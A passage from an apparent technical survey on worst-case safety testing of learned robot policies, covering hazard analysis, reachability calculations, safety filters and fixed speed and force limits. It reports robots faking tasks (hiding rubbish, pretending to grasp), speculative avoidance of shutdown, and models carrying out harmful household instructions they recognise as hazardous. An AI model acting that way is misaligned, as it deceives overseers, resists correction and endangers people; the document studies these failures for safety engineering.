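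A command such as "stop the wheels" can be unsafe in four ways. The robot may not give the command when a worker steps out. It may give the command when it shouldn't, for instance at full speed with a tall stack of boxes on board, which then fall on somebody. It may also give the command too late, or end it too soon and release the brakes while the robot is still on a ramp. Whether a command is unsafe depends on the context, because no engineer would build in one that was always unsafe. The team then works backwards to causes, such as a camera image that was half a second old, and turns each unsafe action into a constraint on the controller.

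Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete. The types do cover every way to get a listed command wrong, but the diagram may be missing commands, and the team may not have thought of every context. Gao and colleagues express the same reservation about the model behind the analysis.

A further problem is that a learned policy turns camera images directly into movements, without separate commands that an engineer could examine. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the task into phases and test the policy in each. They trained a simulated delivery drone to fly through a forest, and analysed take-off, obstacle avoidance and landing separately. For obstacle avoidance, the four types became failing to avoid a tree, swerving when there is no tree, swerving too late, and not swerving enough. They then varied the wind to find out when these happened.

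Without wind, the drone flew around a single tree in all 20 flights, but it came closer to the tree than the 0.25-metre limit allowed. A test that counted only successful flights would have missed this. Success fell to 95% in wind of 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s, mostly because the drone swerved by the wrong amount.

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the policy is safe to use in winds up to 4.5 m/s. Their method found the policy's weakness well enough, but this limit seems generous. A 95% success rate means one failure in 20 flights, which is compatible with a true failure rate of about one in five, and the drone had already broken its own distance rule in still air.

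HAZOP works best on the quantities in the capability lists, such as speed, force and load, where "more" and "less" have an obvious meaning. STPA is better for doors, lifts and signals, and for cases where the robot and a safety device each do something sensible but the combination hurts someone.

### When to strike out a hazard

Testers should remove a hazard from the list only if it is prevented by something the policy cannot alter. In the HAZOP table, they can remove the arm swinging into the aisle, because a piece of metal stops the joint whatever the policy commands. They can also remove the crushed fingers if the light curtain acts directly on the folding machine and the robot cannot switch the curtain off. The other four lines stay in the table.

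A fixed limit is a restriction on speed, force, space or energy that the policy cannot change. This definition does not cover whether engineers can prove that the limit holds. Testers keep the line about speed in their list because an update can raise the speed setting. They can remove it if the maker moves the limit to a separate device with its own speed sensor.

The early release stays on the list because training may change. The solvent also stays, because a policy's good judgement is part of the policy and is unreliable at present. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a simulated test of household robots, includes a case in which GPT-6 Astra recognised a household risk when asked about it but acted unsafely when it controlled the robot. In about half of the harmful episodes, the vision-language models directing the robots never mentioned the hazard or the victim.

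Tsai and colleagues state two conditions that a safety mechanism must meet. The parts of the robot that carry out tasks must not be able to bypass the mechanism, even if they fail, and the robot must still have enough information, time and control to do something safe. For example, if a laser scanner detects a person too late for the robot to stop in time, testers can't rule out a collision, even if the policy cannot tamper with the scanner.

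A safeguard can also add a hazard to the list. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. If the arm were carrying hot coffee, an emergency stop like this could prevent a collision but scald the person it was meant to protect. When the controller accounted for the liquid, the tilt was only 5.3 degrees, but stopping took 0.87 seconds, so the arm needed 0.14 seconds more warning.

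Leveson and Thomas would consider the rule too lenient. In STPA, engineers may not leave out an unsafe action merely because a safeguard exists, since in the worst case the safeguard fails. They have a point, because the mechanical stop can crack and somebody can unplug the light curtain. The sensible compromise is to remove the hazard from the list that the policy's tests must cover, and to add the safeguard to a list of parts that engineers must test for faults. If anybody removes or changes the safeguard, the hazard goes back on the first list.

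### What a list of forces and speeds leaves out

A tester could thoroughly set out the speeds, forces and energies a robot could reach and still miss most of what worries people about a robot in the home. Sinha and colleagues sort the risks of generalist robots into contextual hazards, misalignment and adversarial actors.

Contextual hazards depend on the situation as well as on the robot's movement. Some are physical, such as collisions and falls, and engineers can describe these as a set of positions, speeds and forces to avoid. Others depend on what objects are and how people use them. Serving peanuts to somebody with an allergy, for example, takes no more force than serving them to anyone else. The harm may also come much later, when the robot is in another room. The example robot could move at 0.3 m/s, keep perfect control of its grip and stay within every physical limit, yet still leave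 a box of aerosol cans beside a heater.

Misalignment means that the robot does something its users or society would object to, although nobody asked for harm. The fault may lie in its plan, its movements, or a mismatch between the two. For example, a robot may correctly plan to pick up a bag of crisps but crush it by gripping too hard. Sinha and colleagues also include rude gestures, sweeping rubbish under the rug to look finished, and, more speculatively, gathering resources or avoiding being switched off because this helps the robot with its tasks. A force limit might prevent the robot from crushing the crisps, but it wouldn't stop it from hiding the rubbish.

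Adversarial actors are people who use the robot's abilities for harm or attack its software. They range from a teenager testing what the robot will do on request to an intruder who edits a warning sign out of its camera images. For each ability on the capability lists, such as opening the medicine cupboard for a nurse, testers need to ask who else could get the robot to use it. The worst policy behaviour is then the worst thing a determined person can get the robot to do, which is usually worse than anything it would do by accident.

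Sinha and colleagues deliberately base the taxonomy on imagined robots, and no measurements support it. Its categories also overlap. A robot that mixes bleach with ammonia may have met a contextual hazard, be misaligned, or be obeying a malicious user, depending on why it does so. The overlap hardly matters for scoping, where the aim is to list the hazard. For each capability, testers can ask in what setting it would be harmful, how the robot could use it to finish a job in a way people would hate, and what a malicious user would want it for.

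### Does the list ever end?

A robot that can hold a knife or a screwdriver can in principle stab someone, and one with empty hands can push somebody down the stairs. One objection is that if every such possibility counts, the list never ends and every useful robot fails, so the test does not separate careful makers from careless ones.

The list of events has no end, as the objection says, and Sinha and colleagues accept that nobody can write down every common-sense rule about a home. But Dogramadzi and colleagues point out that testers can list kinds of hazard without listing every instance, so "injures someone with a sharp object" is one entry however many knives the kitchen contains. Somebody has to test for, prevent or openly accept each entry that stays on the list, but a remaining entry isn't a failed test.

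This still leaves a long list and limited time. One way to shorten the work is to rank by severity first and ignore likelihood, because the likelihood of a learned policy's rarest actions is mostly guesswork. Guiochet found that likelihoods were usually too complex or impossible to obtain even for robots that did much less learning, and rated severity by the worst outcome. Kolhar, a test engineer at the humanoid maker Figure AI who writes in a personal capacity, criticises a common scoring method that multiplies severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, each rated from 1 to 10. Under this method, a catastrophic failure that is rare and easy to detect (10 × 1 × 1) gets the same score of 10 as a trivial failure that is rare and hard to detect (1 × 1 × 10).

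Ranking by severity avoids this problem, but it neglects common small injuries. Fingers trapped against a shelf every week would rank below a stabbing that may never happen. It also doesn't distinguish between robots very well, because testers with enough imagination can find a way for almost any capability to cause a death.

Another approach is to limit testing to the credible worst case. Testers plan for a worker who stumbles into the robot's path, but not for one who lies down in front of it in the dark. Harper and Caleb-Solly build on a British principle that a developer must reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", judged by what a competent safety engineer would have found. Testers then try to show that they have considered every category of thing the robot could meet. This makes the work finite, but it relies on someone's judgement of what is credible. Engineers have long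 experience with people and rooms but very little with learned policies. Few would have thought it credible that a robot would learn to hold its gripper in front of the camera and only appear to grasp. Harper and Caleb-Solly also admit that the lowest practicable risk may still be too high, and they leave that problem to legislators.

The last approach is to sort hazards by what the robot would need before it could cause them. Some harmful actions need only one instruction, others need an afternoon of demonstrations, and others need a new gripper. A kitchen robot that already chops vegetables has most of the skill it needs to stab, so a bad instruction may be enough. The box-carrying robot has never handled a blade and would probably need new training. This approach suits learning robots best because it is based on how their behaviour actually changes, and testers can use it to decide what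 to try first.

This approach leaves the boundaries uncertain. RT-2 followed some commands that were not in its robot training data, and some chatbots accepted a harmful task under one wording after refusing it under another, so an action that seems to need new training may need only a better-worded command. The boundaries will also move as policies get better at tasks nobody has shown them, so testers would have to measure them again for each new policy.

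Each of these replies suits a different part of the problem. Using a credible worst case is reasonable for the robot's surroundings, where experience is a decent guide, but much less so for its policy. Testers should decide what to examine first in the policy by what it would take for each behaviour to happen, and makers should use severity to decide where to spend money on fixed limits. The knife hazard then needs different handling for the two robots. The box-carrying robot doesn't need to hold a blade, so its maker can fit a gripper that opens only for wide, flat-sided objects and remove the hazard from the list. The kitchen robot has to hold a knife to be useful, and a force limit low enough to make the tip harmless would probably also stop it from cutting a carrot. The hazard therefore stays on that robot's list, and its maker has to find out what the policy does with a knife when people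 are near.

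## Can the states a robot can reach be calculated?

For hazards that depend on position, speed or force, engineers can sometimes use reachability analysis to calculate the worst case without running the policy. They start with a description of how the robot moves and which commands its motors can carry out, then calculate the reachable set, which is every state the robot could reach from a given start within a given time.

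### From a motion model to a reachable set

The calculation needs a model of motion, a range of allowed commands and a range of disturbances. Suppose the box-carrying robot drives along a straight aisle. Its state is then just two numbers, its position p and its speed v, and the model has two lines:

rate of change of p = v

rate of change of v = u + d

Here u is the acceleration the policy commands, and d is the disturbance from outside influences such as a sloping floor. Suppose also that the motors and brakes allow any u between −2 and 2 m/s² (better brakes than in the earlier stopping test) and a top speed of 1.5 m/s in either direction.

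If the robot starts at rest on a level floor, it gets furthest in one second by accelerating as hard as it can. It reaches top speed after 0.75 seconds and 0.56 metres, then covers another 0.375 metres in the remaining 0.25 seconds, for a total of 0.94 metres. The same limit applies backwards, so no policy can move the robot more than 0.94 metres from its start in that second. A slope that adds at most 0.2 m/s² to the robot's acceleration raises the limit to 0.99 metres, and a fixed speed limit of 0.5 m/s on a level floor lowers it to 0.44 metres.

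*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the main mathematical approach, distinguishes the states a robot can be in at a given moment from those it can pass through at any time up to that moment, which it calls a reachable tube. Safety work usually needs the tube, because a robot could hit somebody after half a second and have moved away by the moment being checked.

### Why this covers policies that don't exist yet

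The policy enters this calculation only through u. Whatever learning, instructions or updates have shaped it, the policy can move the robot only by sending commands, which the motors turn into accelerations between −2 and 2 m/s². The calculation allows for every possible sequence of these accelerations, including those no sensible policy would produce. It therefore covers everything the robot does now or could learn to do, which no number of test runs can do.

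This only works if the range of u comes from the motors or a fixed limit, not from a setting that an update can change. The model must also stay correct whatever the policy does, which is hard to ensure because a policy can change the body it controls. If the 60 kg robot learns to carry the 12 kg its arm can lift, the total mass rises to 72 kg. Brakes that supply 120 newtons then slow it at 1.67 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², and its stopping distance from 1.5 m/s grows from 0.56 to 0.68 metres. An engineer can allow for this by letting the mass vary in the calculation, provided the list of the robot's capabilities includes the heavier load.

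### States nobody can rescue and states a bad policy can ruin

Suppose the robot is driving at 0.5 m/s towards a shelf. It needs 0.5²/(2 × 2) = 0.0625 metres, or 6.25 centimetres, to brake, so if the shelf is 5 centimetres away, the robot will hit it whatever the policy commands. If the shelf is a metre away, a good policy can stop in time, but a bad one can speed up and hit the shelf within a second. Only a test that starts from the second situation can tell the good policy from the bad one, though people might call both situations unsafe.

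| Distance to the shelf | What can happen within one second |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.06 m | Every policy hits the shelf |
| 0.06 to 1.25 m | It depends on the policy |
| More than 1.25 m | No policy can hit the shelf |

With a fixed limit of 0.5 m/s, the middle band ends at 0.5 metres instead of 1.25.

*Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016) uses "minimal" for the set of states from which every possible control leads to the target, and "maximal" for the set from which at least one does. When the target is a collision, no policy can avoid it from a state in the minimal set, and some policy could cause it from any state in the maximal set.

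The minimal set gives the last moment at which a safety device can still prevent the collision. The maximal set is more useful for worst-case behaviour testing, because the policy doesn't need to be tested for this hazard outside it. But the maximal set grows quickly the longer the period considered. Within ten seconds the example robot could drive into most of the shelves in the room, so a bad policy could cause harm from almost anywhere. The maximal set therefore helps mainly when something other than the policy will soon stop the robot, such as a laser scanner wired to the brakes.

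Recent papers usually calculate the minimal set. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026), for example, defines the set to avoid as the states from which the system will fail under some worst-case disturbance, whatever the controls. When such a paper describes a robot as outside the unsafe set, the right commands can still prevent a failure, but the robot's policy may not give them.

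### The Hamilton-Jacobi equation

Simple arithmetic is enough for a straight aisle. For robots that steer around moving people, engineers use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, a doctoral dissertation, sets out for mobile robots. The model of motion becomes

dx/dt = f(x, u, d)

where x is the state (a list of positions, angles and speeds), u is the command, d is the disturbance, and f gives the rate at which each part of the state changes. The disturbance can include another person's movements.

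A function c(x) measures the safety margin in state x, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and is negative when the robot has failed. The value V(x, t) is the smallest margin that will occur between the present time t and an end time T if the robot acts to maximise that margin and the disturbance acts to minimise it. The disturbance can depend on the robot's current command but not on future ones. This gives the disturbance a slight advantage, so the result is conservative. If V is negative, the robot is not guaranteed to avoid failure.

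Nobody can try every sequence of commands, so the calculation works backwards from T. At T no time is left, and V equals c. Just before that, V is either the present margin or the best value the robot can secure for the next moment, whichever is smaller. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give a version for separate time steps and no disturbance, which in the present symbols is

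V(x) = min{ c(x), max over u of V(next state) }

As the time steps shrink to nothing, and with the disturbance included, this becomes

min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V), c(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, T) = c(x)

H(x, ∇V) = max over u, min over d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d)

The term ∂V/∂t is the rate at which V changes with time at a fixed state. The gradient ∇V lists how much V changes with each part of the state, and multiplying it by f gives the rate at which V changes because the robot moves. The Hamiltonian, H, is this rate for the best command against the worst disturbance. The term c − V can never be negative, so V never exceeds the present margin.

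The shelf gives a way to check this. Let p be the distance to the shelf, v the speed (negative when the robot approaches), and b the strongest braking, 2 m/s². The margin c is simply p. Over a long horizon, V for an approaching robot settles at

V = p − v²/(2b)

which is the distance left minus the braking distance. At half a metre from the shelf and 1.5 m/s, V is 0.5 − 0.5625 = −0.0625, so the robot has touched nothing yet but is certain to crash. At 0.5 m/s, V is 0.44. In this formula V changes by 1 for each unit of p and by −v/b for each unit of v, so under full braking H = v + (−v/b) × b = 0. The robot loses distance, but it loses speed at exactly the rate needed to make up for it.

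To find the worst a policy could do, engineers replace "max over u" with "min over u", so that the calculation uses the least safe commands as well as the least safe disturbance. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* gives the general rule that taking the minimum shows whether some command can lead to the target, and taking the maximum shows whether every command does.

### How much room does a person need?

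Now suppose that a person walks straight towards the example robot at 1.6 m/s and never slows down. A separate safety device detects the person and applies the brakes after a reaction time t of 0.2 seconds. Harm here means contact while the robot is still moving. If w is the person's speed, the separation S needed at the moment of detection is

S = vt + v²/(2b) + w(t + v/b)

The first two terms are the robot's stopping distance, as in the earlier test, and the last is the distance the person walks before the robot stops.

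| Step | At 0.5 m/s | At 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's travel before braking, v × 0.2 | 0.10 m | 0.30 m |
| Robot's travel while braking, v²/4 | 0.0625 m | 0.5625 m |
| Time until it stops, 0.2 + v/2 | 0.45 s | 0.95 s |
| Person's travel in that time, at 1.6 m/s | 0.72 m | 1.52 m |
| Separation needed | 0.88 m | 2.38 m |

At both speeds, the person covers most of the distance. In the earlier stopping test, the robot stopped in time when a person stepped out half a metre ahead, but that test assumed the person then stood still. If the person keeps walking, half a metre is too little even with the better brakes.

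The 0.88-metre figure is valid only if a fixed limit holds the robot to 0.5 m/s. Without that limit, the policy could accelerate the robot to 0.9 m/s during the reaction time, before the brakes act. The robot would then travel 0.14 metres before braking and 0.20 metres during it, while the person walked 1.04 metres, for a total of 1.38 metres. If an earlier update had already raised the speed to 1.5 m/s, the separation needed would be 2.38 metres. The safety device must also detect people at the required distance in every direction the robot can drive. The example robot's laser scanner faces forwards, so it cannot enforce any of these distances for somebody behind the robot.

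### Why the cost rises so steeply

The standard solver divides the range of each state variable into steps, stores a value of V at every grid point, and repeats the backward calculation until it reaches the start time. With 100 steps per variable, two variables need 10,000 points, three need a million and six need a trillion. The full example robot has about 21 variables: five for the position, heading, speed and turning rate of its base, twelve for the angles and speeds of six arm joints, and four for the position and velocity of one person. It would need 10⁴² points. A million times more computing power would allow only three more variables. Derajić puts the practical limit at five or six variables.

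Engineers can get around this by replacing the exact reachable set with a simpler shape that contains it. In the one-second example, the robot's position stays within 0.94 metres of its start and its speed within 1.5 m/s, so an engineer could store the set as a rectangle of positions and speeds. The rectangle includes some impossible states, such as a robot that is 0.94 metres ahead but moving backwards at full speed. The guarantee still holds, because if the rectangle contains no collision, neither does the real set. But the impossible states can build up over many time steps until the shape covers the whole room, making the guarantee too weak to be useful. Engineers can also split a machine into parts and calculate each part's reachable states separately, but only if the parts influence one another in limited ways.

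Neural networks can handle more variables than a table can. Engineers train a network to output V for any state, for example by penalising it whenever it violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. Derajić points out that over an unlimited horizon this equation has useless solutions. If V is −5 everywhere and the margin is never below −5, V never changes and never exceeds the margin, so the equation holds even though the network classifies every state as unsafe. Networks trained on the equation alone ended up with this kind of solution even for a pendulum with two state variables.

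To remedy this, Derajić added solved examples from a search that tries only extreme commands, such as full left or full right, because the best evasive command for these models is always an extreme one. The resulting networks worked on 15 simulated systems with up to 13 state variables. Derajić checked them by starting simulations from states that the network classed as safe. On every system, an average of less than 1.2% of these simulations ended in a violation.

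This is a good result for problems that a grid could not handle, but it is a measurement, not a proof. The error rate was measured from randomly chosen starting states, and a policy that training has rewarded for speed might spend much more of its time close to the boundary, where errors are most likely. The search also becomes harder as motors are added, because each one doubles the number of combinations of extreme commands. Six motors have 64 combinations, but the 30 motors of a humanoid would have more than a billion.

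### A robot among pedestrians

In another experiment, Derajić tested whether learned reachability helps a robot cross a crowd. The simulated robot could not drive slower than 0.25 m/s or turn faster than 0.8 radians per second, so it had to keep its distance and also avoid positions from which it could no longer turn away. The calculation treated a pedestrian as an opponent who walks at up to 1.2 m/s and may turn, within a limit, in whatever way is worst for the robot.

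Calculating V for a crowd would take far too many variables, so Derajić calculated it for the robot and one pedestrian, using their relative position, their relative heading and the pedestrian's speed. This took about ten seconds on a graphics card, and training a small network on the result took five and a half minutes. During the run, the network calculated a value for each pedestrian within 3.3 metres, and a formula that approximates the minimum combined these values. A safety filter, a separate program that replaces dangerous commands, used the combined value to correct a simple controller that ignored pedestrians.

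The simulated pedestrians didn't try to avoid the robot. In 100 random scenarios for each crowd size, the robot reached its goal without a collision in about 95% of runs with 5 pedestrians, 92% with 10 and 82% with 15. The best of four other planners had a success rate of 64% with 15 pedestrians. The safer robot didn't take noticeably longer routes, so it wasn't just avoiding the crowd.

An 18% failure rate is still high for a method that plans for the worst case. One likely reason is the shortcut of treating pedestrians one at a time. If the robot can avoid one person only by turning left and another only by turning right, the method judges it safe from each of them, even though it cannot avoid both. Derajić also suspects that some pedestrians turned more sharply than the model allowed and that others came into range too late, but the experiment did not separate these causes.

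### Reachability without written-down states

Every example so far needs somebody to list the state variables and write a formula for the margin. Nobody knows how to do this for an open bag of sweets, whose contents spill in ways that depend on the bag's folds and the friction between the pieces. Nakamura and colleagues therefore used a neural network to learn the state. Their world model compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how these numbers change after each action. A second network learns from labelled images which latent states show a failure. The team then approximated V inside the world model, so they could simulate most of the dangerous experiments.

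They first tried this on a problem with a known answer. A simulated car drives at a constant 1 m/s and must avoid a round obstacle by steering alone. From 250 starting states in which escape was possible, the version that learned from images avoided the obstacle 240 times, compared with 246 for a version that received the car's true position. At telling safe states from unsafe ones, the two versions scored 0.984 and 0.987, where 1 is perfect.

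In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In one failure, the learned value turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, and they lay flat at step 28. Over 50 trials, using this value to override the arm's policy cut the share of trials with a toppled block from 36% to 20%, and the arm completed all the other trials. A competing method reached 22% only with a setting that left 70% of the trials unfinished.

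The last experiment used a real arm and an open bag of Skittles. The team trained the world model on 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of the arm lifting the bag without a spill and 150 of it spilling sweets. They trained a deliberately bad policy on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets in. With an unsealed bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. When the learned value could override it, sweets spilled in 4 of 15 runs, and in three of those only one Skittle fell out.

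The override also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues think the world model recognised the new bags but predicted their movement wrongly. They acknowledge that their system has no formal guarantee, since errors in the world model, the failure labels and the approximate value can add up. Fifteen runs per condition is also a small sample.

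In a further test, the team removed right turns from the car's training data, and the system then classed states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. That mistake errs towards caution, but engineers who used the same incomplete world model to find out what harm a bad policy could cause would miss every collision that needs a right turn. A learned model can support claims about untrained policies only if its data include the movements those policies might make, and testers don't know those movements in advance.

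### Wrong models and too much caution

Even a perfect solution of the equation describes only the model, and the real robot may behave differently. If a wet floor halves the braking to 1 m/s², the separation needed at 1.5 m/s rises from 2.38 to 4.15 metres, and a device set for the dry floor would act too late. Derajić saw milder versions of this on a real delivery robot, whose wheels slipped in turns and whose estimates of people's positions were late and contained errors. During a representative run, the calculated value dropped slightly below zero, which should not happen if the model is right. Adding 5 centimetres to the assumed sizes of the robot and pedestrians helped absorb such errors, and the robot avoided a collision in all ten trials. Ten successes are weak evidence, though, since they are compatible with a true collision rate of about one in four.

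Engineers can protect against wrong models by assuming worse floors and faster people, but the robot then becomes less useful. If the required separation is 2.38 metres, it must stop whenever somebody is within that distance, a circle of about 18 square metres. Workers at their benches would be inside that circle whenever the robot tried to deliver a box. In dense crowds, a planner may find no permitted way forward, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

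It is useful to calculate where the robot can both stay safe and do its job. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) describes the reach-avoid tube, the set of states from which a controller can reach a goal despite the worst disturbance while staying out of an unsafe region. If that set does not include the robot's normal starting point, no controller can guarantee that the robot will do its job safely under the assumptions made. For the example robot, the obvious remedy is to drive slowly near people. At 0.1 m/s it needs only 0.42 metres, but the guarantee covers every policy only if a fixed limit enforces the lower speed.

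Derajić suggests choosing assumed walking speeds and turning rates that cover most recorded pedestrians. This is sensible if the robot would otherwise never move, but the guarantee then applies only to people who walk like most of those recorded, and may not cover a child who runs out from behind a shelf.

### Hazards without a position or speed

However good the model is, it is unclear how the calculation can include hazards that depend on what objects mean to people, such as serving peanuts to somebody with an allergy. Sinha and colleagues argue that it is extremely difficult to define a state that captures both physical quantities and such meanings. For instance, switching off a building's electricity is safe only during scheduled maintenance, and a container whose lid somebody loosened earlier is unsafe to grip in certain places, although it may look unchanged.

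An engineer can add variables for scheduled maintenance and loose lids, but each one makes the calculation harder and, as with written requirements, somebody has to think of the hazard first. Learned states help with some failures that are hard to describe but easy to recognise in a picture, such as spilled sweets. They would not help with the peanuts, because a safe meal could look exactly the same on camera.

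## Can fixed limits replace tests of the learned part?

A calculated safe distance protects people only if some part of the robot enforces it. If that part works regardless of what the policy does, engineers might be able to prove that it works without testing the policy.

### The case for testing only the limit

Suppose the maker of the box-carrying robot updates its policy every week. If n independent test runs produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, so 3,000 clean runs support a rate below one in a thousand. At one minute each, those runs take 50 hours, and the result may not hold after next week's update. A separate speed limiter needs just as many runs, but its result still holds after each policy update, because the update can't change the limiter.

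Engineers can also test a limiter more harshly than they can test a policy. They can replace the policy with a program that always commands full speed towards the nearest person. In a straight aisle, no policy could do worse, so a limiter that handles this program will handle any policy the robot might learn.

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that robotics engineers already put fixed limits around controllers they don't fully trust. The argument for relying on such limits instead of testing the learned part is strong, and for collisions it is close to decisive. But it works only if the limits hold and cover every harm that matters.

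### Speed-and-separation monitoring

In speed-and-separation monitoring, a sensor measures the distance to the nearest person and a safety controller lowers the robot's permitted speed as that distance shrinks. Solving the earlier separation formula for v gives the permitted speed. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, braking of 2 m/s² and a person who walks at 1.6 m/s, it is

v = 2(√(S + 0.68) − 1)

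| Distance to the nearest person | Permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 0.32 m or less | 0 |
| 0.5 m | 0.17 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.59 m/s |
| 2 m | 1.27 m/s |
| 2.38 m or more | 1.5 m/s |

The robot must stand still when somebody is within 32 centimetres, because that is how far the person walks during the reaction time. The figures also depend on the robot not speeding up during that time, so the safety controller has to block commands to go faster as well as measure the speed.

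This works well for driving between shelves but is useless for handing someone a box, because the robot would have to stop before the person could take it.

### Power and force limiting

Power and force limiting lets a robot touch people but keeps the contact too weak to injure them. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) cites ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, as early guidance on the method for robots that work alongside people.

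Engineers can limit force by capping the current to a motor, which caps its torque. A cap of 20 newton-metres at the example robot's shoulder would limit a push half a metre away to 40 newtons. But the arm could not then do its job, because an 8 kg box weighs 78 newtons and holding it at that distance takes 39 newton-metres, even ignoring the weight of the arm.

A controller could raise the cap whenever the wrist sensor detects a box. People's safety would then depend on that sensor, and a false reading would let an empty arm push with 78 newtons. The box also raises the robot's mass to 68 kg, so the robot must slow from 0.5 to 0.47 m/s to keep its collision energy at 7.5 joules.

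### A trusted controller that takes over

Another approach, called runtime assurance, pairs the policy with a much simpler, verified controller. A switch transfers control to the simple controller when the robot gets close to danger. Engineers then have to prove only that the switch acts in time and that the simple controller can keep the robot safe after it takes over.

It is easy to set the switch to act too late, because the robot can speed up between checks. Suppose the simple controller just applies the brakes, and the switch checks the robot every 0.1 seconds. At 0.5 m/s the robot needs 6.25 centimetres to stop. But just after a check, the policy might accelerate as hard as it can until the next one. The robot would then cover 6 centimetres, reach 0.7 m/s and need another 12.25 centimetres to brake. The switch must therefore act when the shelf is still 18.25 centimetres away. With a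 check every 0.01 seconds, 7.3 centimetres would be enough.

### Control barrier functions

A takeover is abrupt, and a robot that brakes hard every few minutes is difficult to work with. A safety filter can instead make the smallest correction that keeps the robot safe. Many filters use a control barrier function, h(x), which is positive when the robot's state x is inside the safe region, zero on the region's boundary and negative outside it.

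The usual model of the robot's motion is

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

Here f gives how the state changes by itself, and g gives the effect of the command u. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which the safety margin h changes under the command. The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. The margin may shrink, but the permitted rate falls to zero as the robot approaches the boundary. If the model is right, a robot that starts in the safe set never leaves it, a property called forward invariance. The filter picks the permitted command closest to the policy's.

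If the example robot must stay at least 10 centimetres from a shelf, h is its distance from the shelf minus 10 centimetres. The command is the robot's speed, and α(h) is k times h, with k equal to 1 per second. The robot may then approach the shelf no faster than h metres per second. If the policy requests 0.5 m/s when h is 0.8 metres, the filter changes nothing. If it requests the same speed when h is 0.2 metres, the filter lowers the speed to 0.2 m/s.

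A poor choice of k can make a robot unsafe even when the proof is correct. If k is 10, the filter doesn't reduce a requested speed of 0.5 m/s until h is 5 centimetres, but the robot needs 6.25 centimetres to brake. The condition still guarantees safety for the model, in which speed changes instantly, but the real robot overruns the boundary. Engineers can fix this by including the braking distance in h or deriving h from a reachability calculation, but they still have to measure the brakes.

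### What to test about a limit

Testers should first check that the limit is independent of the policy. They should try to change the limit through every route that can change the robot's behaviour, and crash the policy's computer to see whether the limit still holds. Some humanoid makers design for this independence. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) describes an Italian company that combines AI with independent safety-critical control systems.

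Learned models can also stop robots near people. Such a stop is useful as an extra layer, but it depends on the model's judgement, so testers need to examine it rather than count it as a fixed limit. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's tasks and leaves the movements to another model. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that it halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed only when the area was clear. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, calls such a stop a key requirement in collaborative safety standards. But the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, and Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the stopping feature "is not a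 guaranteed safety-rated system".

Testers should measure reaction time from the moment a person appears until the wheels stop, with the robot carrying its heaviest load and its computer busy. In *Gemini Robotics 2*, a review of the release for the software company eesel, Utomo (2026) reports that the streaming version of ER 2 accepts at most one image per second. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers at least 1.6 metres between images, whereas the calculation above allowed 0.2 seconds for the entire reaction.

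To simulate sensor failure, testers can unplug the scanner, cover it, or feed it old data. In each case the robot should stop, because it cannot detect whether somebody is close. Old data is probably the most dangerous fault, since every reading looks normal. A safety controller can guard against it by rejecting any reading with an outdated time stamp.

The fallback action also needs its own tests. If the gripper has pinned somebody's hand against a bench, locking the joints keeps the hand there. Tsai and colleagues point out that a robot that abandons a task while carrying a full container still has to put the container down. A humanoid that needs power to stay upright may fall on somebody when it is switched off. Testers should therefore trigger the fallback at bad moments, such as halfway through a lift or on a ramp.

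All of this is a lot of work, but it does not grow as the policy learns.

### Harm inside every limit

Some of the harms described earlier, such as mixing bleach with ammonia or handing a one-year-old an uncut blueberry, can happen at normal speed and force. A speed or force limit low enough to prevent them would also prevent the robot from cleaning or serving food.

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) separates action safety, which concerns physical constraints, from decision safety, which concerns whether an action is appropriate in its context. It also considers human-centred safety, which concerns whether the robot does what people intend and expect. Fixed limits deal mainly with action safety.

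An engineer can sometimes make a bad decision physically impossible to carry out, for example by putting ammonia in a cupboard with a lock the robot can't open. This is a good solution for hazards that somebody has thought of, and makers should use it more. The robot has to recognise other hazards itself.

*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026) shows that a model's general knowledge may help little. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a low-cost arm on three household tasks with obvious hazards, such as "put the knife in the toy basket". It never refused. It attempted the harmful task in all 15 trials and completed it in 4. The model could give up on a goal it couldn't achieve, but it never cited the hazard as a reason.

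Grover then evaluated a simple check in which the same model is given the same camera images before the first movement and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. This check would have stopped all 15 harmful instructions and none of the 15 harmless ones. So the model had the relevant knowledge, but the control loop, which kept prompting it for the next movement, did not use that knowledge.

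That is a large difference for one extra question, but the sample is small. Even if the trials were independent, 15 successes out of 15 are compatible with a true miss rate of nearly one in five.

### The ASIMOV benchmark

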